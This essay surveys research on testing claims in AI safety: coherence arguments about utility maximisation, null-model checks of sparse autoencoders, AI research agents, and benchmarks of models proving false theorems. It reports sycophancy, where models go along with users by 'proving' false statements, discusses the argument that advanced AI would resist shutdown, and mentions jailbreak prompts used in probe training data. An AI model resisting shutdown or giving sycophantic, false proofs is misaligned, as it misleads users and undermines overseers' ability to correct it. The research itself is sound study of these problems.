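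The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to the step from utility maximisation to dangerous behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that ranks that exact sequence of twitches highest. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) adds the example of someone who pays to fly abroad and back. They end up where they started with less money, but they haven't fallen for a money pump, because they wanted the trip. The article argues that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals.

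*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) made a constructive version of Shah's point. An agent's utility can depend on its actions as well as their results, so a trading system could value both profit and not having broken the rules to get it, and still maximise expected utility.

The critic in Thornley's comments had written earlier that coherence arguments can't show that an agent must have preferences, and considers this the same objection in plain English. Philosophers outside AI safety had been discussing incomplete preferences for years. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe that such preferences are found throughout ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to accommodate them.

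So the field had sceptics, and the missing knowledge was not obscure. Defenders had met poor objections before, which may have made them less receptive to a good one. In a review comment on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, one commenter complained that most objectors know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and have never heard of the others. That was apparently true of many of them, but the other theorems don't establish completeness either. An early commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* said that the post seemed wrong, but that they were too busy to explain why and expected someone else to do it.

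### What an AI search would have needed

Once someone states the claim precisely, finding a counterexample is trivial. An agent can have consistent strict preferences among three options in only 19 ways, including having none, and a computer can check them all instantly. Thirteen fit a utility function in which equal utility means no preference. In the other six, the agent prefers one option, A, to another, A−, but has no preference between the third, B, and either of them. It then remains only to show that an agent with such preferences can avoid dominated strategies. Thornley did this in a paragraph, and an AI system that can refute the 3SUM hypothesis would have little difficulty doing the same.

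The hard part is stating the claim precisely, which requires specifying whether an agent consists of its preferences or only its choices, whether it can remember past offers and foresee later ones, and what its utility function may depend on. These decisions can determine whether the claim is true. If utility can depend on the agent's entire history, then, as Shah points out, every agent counts as a utility maximiser, so no counterexample exists. But the claim then can't be used to predict whether a machine will resist shutdown. The claim has content if utility can depend only on the options themselves, but then A, A− and B are a counterexample.

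A search should therefore test the whole argument, from exploitation to resisting shutdown, under each reading. Otherwise a defender could use the trivial reading to answer objections and the stronger one to draw conclusions about AI. Sra's rule that a counterexample must respect the original conditions would be hard to apply here, because the published versions differ and most don't state their conditions.

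Asking a model to derive the claim in Lean from each theorem cited for it would have been a more modest task, and would probably have exposed the problem years earlier. The derivation from the complete class theorem would have stopped where it needs complete preferences, just as a formal proof of Adam's convergence would have stopped at the factor with the wrong sign.

Even this can fail if the person translating the claim makes the disputed assumption without noticing. The critic's small theorem describes the agent by a function that returns a price for every pair of worlds. An agent with a price for every pair has no gaps in its preferences, so the definition of an agent already includes completeness. The proof would pass Lean's check, but completeness would not appear in the list of assumptions.

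## Sparse autoencoders: an empirical assumption in interpretability

One agent with incomplete preferences is enough to refute a claim about all rational agents. Most claims about trained AI systems only describe what usually happens, so a single exception is weak evidence against them. To test such a claim, researchers need to know how often it would appear to hold if it were false, which requires building a comparison in which it is false.

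Sparse autoencoders are among the most popular tools in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Some researchers hoped they would eventually help detect deception by AI models. Much of the work on them assumed that they find the units in which a network computes. In 2025 several teams tested that assumption, or predictions that seemed to follow from it, and most of the results were disappointing.

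### From neurons to features

When a language model reads text, its activity at any point is a long list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Most neurons don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap but remain distinguishable if only a few concepts are present at once.

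A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these patterns from recordings of the first network's activity. Its encoder turns the activity x into a much longer list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a fixed direction, d₁, d₂ and so on, and adds these up in proportion to their strengths. The result is a reconstruction, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, sometimes with a constant added. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

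‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly.

Suppose two neurons have activities 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activity exactly from the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or from the third alone, at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the third feature. This is the right result if the network uses that pattern of activity to represent, say, DNA sequences. But training would favour the third feature just as much if the network used the two neurons for separate purposes and they were often active together. The loss function favours short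 descriptions, so concluding that the network itself uses the features in the shortest description requires a further assumption.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and studied 4,096 of the resulting features. One responded to DNA sequences and another to Hebrew script. A member of the team scored features and neurons for how easily they could be interpreted, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. The team took no position on whether networks really are made of features or features are just a convenient description, although it leaned towards the first view because similar features turned up in a second model.

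Others later applied the method to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), earlier researchers treated strong scores on four standard measures as evidence that autoencoders had found a model's true features.

### A network that has learned nothing

A high score supports the assumption only if an autoencoder would have scored lower if the assumption were false. One way to test this is with a null model, a deliberately meaningless comparison on which a sound method should find nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used networks with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). These networks have the same structure as a language model but have learned nothing, so they shouldn't contain learned concepts.

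They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they made several random versions, including one in which every weight was drawn at random from a distribution with the same average and spread as the trained weights. They then trained autoencoders on both the trained and the random networks.

To score a feature, they showed another language model some texts that activated it and asked for an explanation, such as "active on legal terms". The model then had to use the explanation to tell which words in other examples activated the feature. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model they tested, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped.

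This could have meant the scoring method gave everything a good score. To rule that out, they also fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The probable explanation is that a random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a pattern that appears whenever the text contains the word "cat", and the explanation "active on the word cat" is easy to check. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained networks, features in later layers depended less and less on single words, whereas in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. So the trained networks did contain something more abstract, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference.

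Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. For the version published in 2026, they used a title that identifies the metrics as the problem, which is closer to what they showed. They showed that a high score doesn't imply that the network has learned a concept. The assumption that autoencoders find a network's real units could still be true, but one of the main arguments for it no longer held.

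### How random is a random direction?

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In the strictest version that randomised directions, they gave each feature a fixed random direction, so training could change when the feature was active but not its direction. In a looser version, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points.

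On a language model with two billion parameters, the looser version did almost as well as a normal autoencoder. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and reconstructed 79 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, compared with 85 per cent. It did as well or better at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

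This result is less damning than it sounds, because the looser version could still learn a great deal while staying "close" to its starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting one. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

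The version with fixed directions is a better null model. It did worse than normal autoencoders on reconstruction, where it captured only 58 per cent of the variation, and on editing, where it scored between 0.57 and 0.62 compared with their 0.72 to 0.74. But in one comparison it matched a normal autoencoder, at 0.70, on how well a single feature can identify a known concept such as the topic of a news story. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a given topic by chance. That measure therefore seems to provide almost no evidence for the assumption, while editing and reconstruction provide some.

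Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activity for 100 neurons from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, as in real networks. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent.

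When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so 3,200 features aren't too many to recover from 100 neurons. This experiment tests an empirical method in the way that planted false claims test a mathematical search. It also shows that reconstruction scores can't distinguish an autoencoder that finds nearly half the features from one that finds almost none.

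### Looking for harmful intent

Even if nobody can list a network's true units, finding them should make some practical tasks easier, such as detecting from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is grammatical. The usual tool for detecting a concept like this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the neurons' activities with weights fitted to labelled examples. If an autoencoder has already isolated the relevant concepts, a probe that uses a few of its features should need less data and make fewer mistakes.

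Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes in situations that should favour autoencoders, such as having few training examples or many wrong labels. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but on average they did worse in every situation. Adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

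The blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising results for autoencoders repeatedly fooled the team at first, but the advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard on the alternative. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!" A researcher who wants a method to win can easily stop improving its competitor too soon, even if every statement in the resulting paper is true.

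Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025 on a task closer to AI safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are text added to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, none of which were in the training data.

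They expected ordinary probes to do well on familiar prompts, but thought a probe using only a few autoencoder features might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. On unfamiliar prompts, however, the ordinary probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single feature couldn't separate the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

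The autoencoder's reconstruction had lost some of the information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on it instead of on the original activity, the probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

It is hard to say how much this counts against the assumption. Harmful intent may not be one of the network's own units, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no feature for it. Or the unit may exist and the autoencoder missed it. Smith and colleagues say they are now much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. But they made the prediction before they saw the results and could have counted a success as support, so they were right to count the failure against the assumption.

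They were persuaded more by how rarely anyone had found a task on which autoencoders beat a good alternative than by any single failure. They gave fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. This argument, like any from a failed search, depends on people having looked hard in the right places. This study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues are also not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

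### A narrower claim

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, accept the negative results but think they concern the wrong use of autoencoders. If you already know which concept you want, you can collect labelled examples and train a probe. Autoencoders are useful when you don't know what to look for, because they produce candidate concepts without needing labelled examples. Peng and colleagues repeated the argument in a 2026 position paper, which proposes uses such as auditing models and generating hypotheses in the social sciences.

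Smith and colleagues had their own example of this. One of their autoencoder's features responded to question marks, and it separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones surprisingly well because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which also made the ordinary probe more reliable, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed.

People can protect a claim by restricting it after a failure, as Lakatos's characters did with Euler's formula. Here, though, the narrower claim predates the failure. In an online exchange about the DeepMind results, one of the researchers recalled that people had originally hoped to discover unknown concepts, represent them crisply, and break a network's activity down completely. The researcher still considered the first hope promising, but a weaker claim on its own.

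The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disagreed that probing experiments test the other two. Marks also thinks autoencoders can help with concepts people already know. For example, a system that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. An autoencoder can help remove that influence without the labelled examples isolating gender that a probe would need.

The narrower claim no longer depends on the original assumption, because a list of candidate concepts can be useful even if the network computes in some other way. But it also needs a fair comparison with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find flaws in datasets, then found that simpler methods worked about as well, including looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

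Other researchers are still trying to make the stronger claim, that autoencoders find a network's real units, true. If they did, two autoencoders trained on the same activity should find the same units. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained this way learn different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes changes that make the results far more stable, but still "far from perfect". Stability wouldn't prove that the units are real, because two autoencoders could also agree on the word patterns in a random network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that their differing designs, goals and settings make it hard to judge how well the method works.

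### Who ran the null model, and when

Researchers were making this obvious check well before 2025. In the summer of 2023, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compared autoencoder features with random directions. That October, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the result. They found many features for single words, such as "span" and "file", and others that they couldn't interpret. They concluded that training the model creates a richer structure than the text alone provides.

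That conclusion was probably right for their model. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones when the networks were small, and that the gap narrowed as they got larger. The null model had therefore produced a reassuring result in the easiest setting, and another 15 months passed before anyone repeated the test across the layers of much larger language models and got a different result. Meanwhile, researchers kept using the same kind of score. One team did compare trained and random networks in 2024, but on chess games, where the trained networks scored much higher.

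A lack of ideas can't explain the delay, because Julius Adebayo and colleagues had tested a different interpretability method on random networks in 2018, and Heap and colleagues cite that work as their model. Computing time is not a good explanation either, since each autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single chip.

A more likely reason is that sparse autoencoders had already passed the check once, and researchers had more obvious work to do. Smith and colleagues recommend that future research spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which suggests that much of the effort had gone there. A new design with a better score is also easier to publish than a rerun of an old control on a larger model, which looks like duplication unless the control fails.

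This looks like confirmation bias in the research community as a whole, without much bias in individual researchers. The people who popularised the method tested it against a null model, hid the labels from the person scoring it and declined to claim that the features were real. Several of the researchers who later reported that it didn't work had helped develop it. The weak point was that the community came to treat a result from a one-layer model as background knowledge about models in general.

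### Could AI agents run such tests?

Repeating an old control on every new model is tedious work that seems well suited to AI agents. The best recent evidence on how well they choose and interpret experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight unpublished machine learning tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment but never writes the code for it. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

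Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, but because there were only eight tasks, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

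The separate coding agent makes the result easier to interpret, because a model can't do well just by being a better programmer. It doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Opus 4.8's efficiency was 0.84 times the experts' with the coding agent and 0.80 times when it also did the coding itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn allow $2.50 an hour for an H100, so a 12-hour autoencoder run would cost $30. An agent could train autoencoders on a dozen random networks for less than it costs to hire an expert for a day. But two of Jaffe and Sherburn's findings suggest caution.

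One weakness is that models were worse than experts at judging whether a difference was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each, and a run typically differed from the average for its experiment by about a fifth of the usual difference between successive experiments. An agent that ignores this variation will sometimes mistake noise for a discovery. A null model test often depends on a small gap, such as 0.88 compared with 0.90, so this weakness matters more there than in a search for large improvements.

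The problem may be fairly easy to correct. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed what would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, although the interval around that estimate includes no improvement.

Every task had a score that measured progress quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though the experts still had the score and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Testing an assumption is more like working without a score, because the usual score may not mean anything. An agent told to raise an autoencoder's interpretability score would probably do it well, and would repeat the field's mistake faster than people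 could.

### False alarms

*TasteVal* doesn't measure how often an agent wrongly reports that a sound result has failed, which matters as much for this purpose as how often it catches a real failure. Suppose agents test 100 empirical assumptions, of which ten are false. If they flag 60 per cent of the false assumptions and 20 per cent of the true ones, they flag six false assumptions and 18 true ones, so three out of four flags are wrong. If they flagged only 2 per cent of the true ones, about three out of four flags would be right.

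An apparent empirical refutation can take weeks to dismiss, whereas a false refutation in mathematics is usually quick to dismiss because its certificate fails when someone checks it. The agent may have trained the autoencoder badly, chosen an unsuitable null model or been unlucky with the random seed. A failure to reproduce a result is especially ambiguous, since a mistake in the setup can also cause it.

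One could estimate the rate much as with planted false claims, by giving agents a mix of findings that several teams have confirmed and findings that later tests overturned. The agents should also have to show that their setup can produce a positive result when there is something to find, as Korznikov and colleagues did with invented features. Heap and colleagues showed with a noise control that their scoring method could also produce a bad result.

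### Running a test and thinking of it

Agents seem closer to being able to run these tests than to suggest them. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the experts' solutions didn't either. Of the experts' solutions, 72 per cent combined existing methods, 20 per cent followed a known recipe and 8 per cent changed a component.

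By this standard, the null model test of 2025 required no invention. It combined an idea from 2018 with a tool from 2023, and current models often propose such combinations. A one-sentence instruction to train the same autoencoder on a random network of the same size and see whether the scores fall would have been enough, but somebody had to suspect that they might not fall.

*TasteVal* can't show whether models have such suspicions, because it gives them the problem to work on. Anthropic studied the choice of problem more directly in August 2026 with a benchmark called TASTE. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to choose the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers themselves were about 77 per cent accurate. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent with maximum reasoning and 48 per cent with little. With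 so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Low agreement with experts may not be a bad sign here. Anthropic focused on pairs on which researchers agreed, because the others had no clear answer to score against. If the field undervalues some test, a model that rightly preferred it would score lower. In 2024, a panel of interpretability researchers might well have ranked work on a better autoencoder above another run on random weights.

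## Do AI models share the beliefs they are asked to test?

A language model that disagreed with a field about what needs testing would be useful, but models will probably agree, because they learn about the field mostly from what its members have written, including their assumptions. Developers then train the models to give answers that people rate highly. A model asked about a claim that seems settled may therefore repeat the field's opinion, with more confidence than most researchers would express. If models overlook the same untested claims as researchers do, Premise 5 of the argument for using them fails.

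The 3SUM refutation gives some reason for hope. Virginia Vassilevska Williams tested two public models, and both reached the refutation's conclusion despite doubting it. A model can apparently share a field's belief and still refute it, at least if someone tells it where to look and a proof can settle the question.

### Wason's task for language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's number task. Each model had up to 45 rounds and stated its current guess at the rule before each test. Each starting triple fitted four different rules. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, have mixed signs, and include at least one multiple of 3.

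The models' success rate in finding the rule ranged from 6 per cent for a small Qwen model to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Even Gemini tried only about two conflicting triples for every three that fitted, whereas the students who got Wason's rule right first time had tried almost twice as many conflicting triples as fitting ones. When three Qwen models could reason at length before answering, they found the rule more often, but a smaller share of the triples they tried conflicted with their guess.

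Jhaveri and colleagues then borrowed two remedies from research on people. One was the DAX and MED version of the task, in which the exceptions to a rule become a second rule to discover. The other was an instruction to pick a property of the model's last triple and try the opposite. With these prompts, the average success rate of the six models that reasoned before answering rose from 42 to 56 per cent. Three of the other five models did worse with the DAX and MED prompt, perhaps because keeping track of two rules was too hard for them.

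Klayman and Ha pointed out that testing cases that fit your guess is a mistake only when the guess is too narrow. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) has 100 games designed to produce guesses that are too narrow. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and guess "vertebrates" when the answer is "animals". The games use categories instead of numbers because models have very likely read about the 2, 4, 6 task.

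GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of the twelve models, won 75 per cent of its games and expected a fit in only 27 per cent of its tests. Models without training in extended reasoning expected a fit in 66 to 82 per cent of their tests and won at most 41 per cent of their games. This correlation doesn't show that negative tests caused the wins, since a stronger model might be better both at choosing tests and at winning. The prompt experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues is better evidence of causation, because it changed how the same models searched. Neither study includes a model from the second half of 2026.

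### Proofs of false theorems

Models also tend towards sycophancy, which means going along with what a user says or wants even when the user is wrong. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured this in *BrokenMath* with 501 false theorems made by altering mathematics competition problems. When asked for proofs, GPT-5 supplied one for 28.5 per cent of the theorems, Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1 per cent.

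The problem was worse on harder questions. When a question required a proof, GPT-5 "proved" the false version 21 per cent of the time if it could solve the original, and 47 per cent of the time if it couldn't. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to use AI models to test open claims, which are usually hard.

Petrov and colleagues also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false theorem. It tried in 97.7 per cent of cases, although it had "proved" more than half of the false theorems when asked. So the wording of the request largely determined which side it argued. The 97.7 per cent counts attempts, not valid disproofs, so it doesn't show that the model could identify which side was right.

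The best models of 2026 make this mistake much less often. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that since August has used claims that recent papers refuted. One claim is that in some group of odd order, two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. The model has to try to prove the claim. It gets three points for saying that the claim is false, two for admitting that it has no proof or has changed the claim, one for changing the claim without saying so, and none for a false proof. A model that always admitted it had no proof would therefore score 66.7 per cent.

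| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August claims, all of which were false, and never claimed to have proved one. In 77 it said the claim was false, and in the other 91 it said it couldn't find a proof. A model can therefore be honest about not finding a proof and still fail to detect that the claim is false. Astra might have identified more of the false claims if the prompt had asked for a refutation.

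A model that called everything false would get a perfect score on this test, so a fairer test has to include true claims. Dekoninck and colleagues tried this with 56 pairs of statements from March, each containing one true statement and one altered to be false, and told three models that they could disprove a statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 81 per cent of the true statements but only 61 per cent of the false ones, and the two weaker models were also right more often about the true statements. Some of the difference may arise because reviewers had kept the false statements that looked plausible, which even an unbiased judge would find harder to reject.

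### From 9 per cent to 70 counterexamples

In early 2025, models were poor at finding counterexamples even when they were told that one existed. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 subtly wrong programs from programming contests, excluding those that random inputs could break. Models had to find an input that made each program give a wrong answer. The best model, o3-mini, succeeded on about 9 per cent of the programs, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve nearly half of the underlying contest problems from scratch.

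Newer models readily propose counterexamples. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. The researchers instructed the first model not to assume that a conjecture was true just because someone had stated it. Problems it couldn't resolve went to a stronger model, and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro. Together the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved.

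This would be surprising if the models leaned strongly towards proving things, but the numbers exaggerate how good they are at refutation. No expert checked the results. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84 per cent of them, and Jenne and colleagues warn that it may share the first copy's errors. Many of the counterexamples exploited careless wording, such as a single-point graph that whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude. On the conjectures left for Astra, proofs outnumbered counterexamples by 11 to 6.

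Training may also have favoured proof over refutation. Li, Li and colleagues argue in *Learning to Disprove* (2026) that research on AI for mathematics has concentrated almost entirely on proofs. They trained a model to find counterexamples and verify them in Lean, using about 575,000 problems, each made by deleting a condition from a proved theorem. Its first-attempt success rate was 47 to 74 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest model they compared it with. Some of the weakness at refutation therefore seems to come from a lack of practice, which developers can correct.

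### Persistence, breadth and reputation

Even a model that shares a field's beliefs can search longer than its members would. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which they could resolve by submitting a proof or disproof in Lean. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 per cent of a random subset of 100. The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, so the results show what persistence can do on questions people have hardly examined. Many assumptions in alignment may also have received little scrutiny.

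Breadth of knowledge helped with the unit distance conjecture, where the counterexample came from a distant branch of number theory. In the remarks collected by Alon and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood suggests using AI to find more such connections between fields. But when Adamczewski gave some models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult, they did no better. The models may already have learned what they needed from such papers in training, or the papers may have contained little about these obscure conjectures.

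The effect of reputation on models is harder to test. Igor Pak's students gave up on a merely probable counterexample partly because they needed jobs. A model has no career to protect, so it loses nothing by spending a week attacking a claim that turns out to be true, or by attacking a senior researcher's favourite theorem. However, the companies that run the models do have reputations to protect.

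### The same mistakes in different models

Asking several models would protect against one model's blind spots if their mistakes were unrelated. But Bradley (2024) found in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that different models tend to give the same wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the overlap is larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become more alike.

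*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. For human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53 per cent at a correlation of 0.2 and 67 per cent if the errors are independent. The comparison with people is rough, because the human range comes from earlier research and a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The three models are also old now.

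Models can resemble one another without resembling the field. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), three models re-proved all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what was available at each point in the book. The models' choices of which earlier results to cite overlapped nearly twice as much with one another as with the human proofs. This is limited evidence about modern mathematicians, because the human proofs come from a single ancient textbook and three of the five runs used the same model. But it suggests that models may notice things a field has missed while all missing something else.

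### Remedies and how they work

The simplest remedy is a two-sided prompt, which asks for a proof or a disproof without hinting at which one the user wants. Adamczewski's test uses this approach, as does the harder test that Adamczewski and Bloom built from Erdős's problems. However, a model may still spend nearly all its time on a proof and mention at the end that it found no counterexample. The three models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested in March leaned towards "true" even with a two-sided prompt.

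It would be better to split the runs in advance, giving half only the task of proving the claim and the other half only the task of refuting it. This would make some use of sycophancy, since models tend to argue whichever side they are given. None of these studies measured how much this would improve detection power. The closest thing they tested is the DAX and MED prompt, which also makes the search for exceptions a separate task.

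A second remedy is to hide researchers' opinions from the model. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price were using GPT-5.2 on Erdős's problems. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that the model made little progress if they said a problem was open, so they learned to write prompts that made the problem seem easier. This anecdote isn't a controlled comparison, and it concerns how hard a problem seems more than whether a conjecture is true. A model told that a problem is open may give up early whether it is trying to prove or disprove the conjecture. Jenne and colleagues likewise told their second and third models not to infer from the label "open" that a conjecture was unsolvable, but they didn't run the same models without that instruction.

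Hiding the label can't remove what a model learned in training, so the model will probably still recognise a famous claim. One could restate the claim in unfamiliar terms, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced Wason's numbers with animals and plants, but a careless restatement can change the claim. Ignoring the literature also risks repeating earlier work. Barreto and Price announced a solution to one problem, and within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. It seems sensible to withhold the literature during the search and consult it when checking the result.

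Warning models that a claim may be false helps to some extent. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check whether a theorem was true before proving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, a similar warning combined with repeated self-checking reduced the rate from 55.5 to 32.1 per cent. Additional training on good responses reduced it only to 50.9 per cent, and choosing answers by the model's stated confidence hardly helped.

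Having a fresh copy of the model check the work, as Price did, may prevent the model from defending its own answers. Petrov and colleagues found that weaker models accepted more false theorems when the conversation made the theorems look like their own, although GPT-5 was largely unaffected. But a fresh copy has the same training and is likely to have the same gaps.

Using models from different developers is meant to reduce that overlap. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on the grading of proofs from a 2026 olympiad. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions scored 47 per cent in the final human grading. Opus itself gave them 59 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 66 per cent and GPT-5.4 gave 47 per cent. A panel of all three, which discussed large disagreements and then took the lowest mark, gave 46 per cent. The panel avoided the inflated marks from Opus and Gemini, but GPT-5.4 alone would have done just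 as well. The human graders had also read the panel's explanations, so their agreement with it wasn't fully independent.

Researchers can measure how much a model's bias matters by planting false claims, though this doesn't reduce the bias. BrokenArXiv comes close to such a test, because it uses claims that people made and someone later refuted. If Astra's result of 77 out of 168 is representative, Astra detects a little under half of claims like these, even when the prompt asks for a proof. Deleting conditions, as Li and colleagues did, could supply many more planted claims with little effort, although some would still be true because the deleted condition was unnecessary.

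### Claims without a certificate

How much a model's bias matters depends on the kind of claim it is testing. With a formal statement, bias can make the model miss a counterexample, but it can't make a wrong counterexample pass Lean's check. With an empirical regularity, bias can also affect which experiments the model runs and how it interprets the results, although other people can repeat the experiments. Conceptual arguments, such as the argument that intelligent systems will resist being switched off, often can't be checked by formal proof or experiment. The model's judgement is then the evidence, and bias affects both its search for flaws and its conclusion about the argument.

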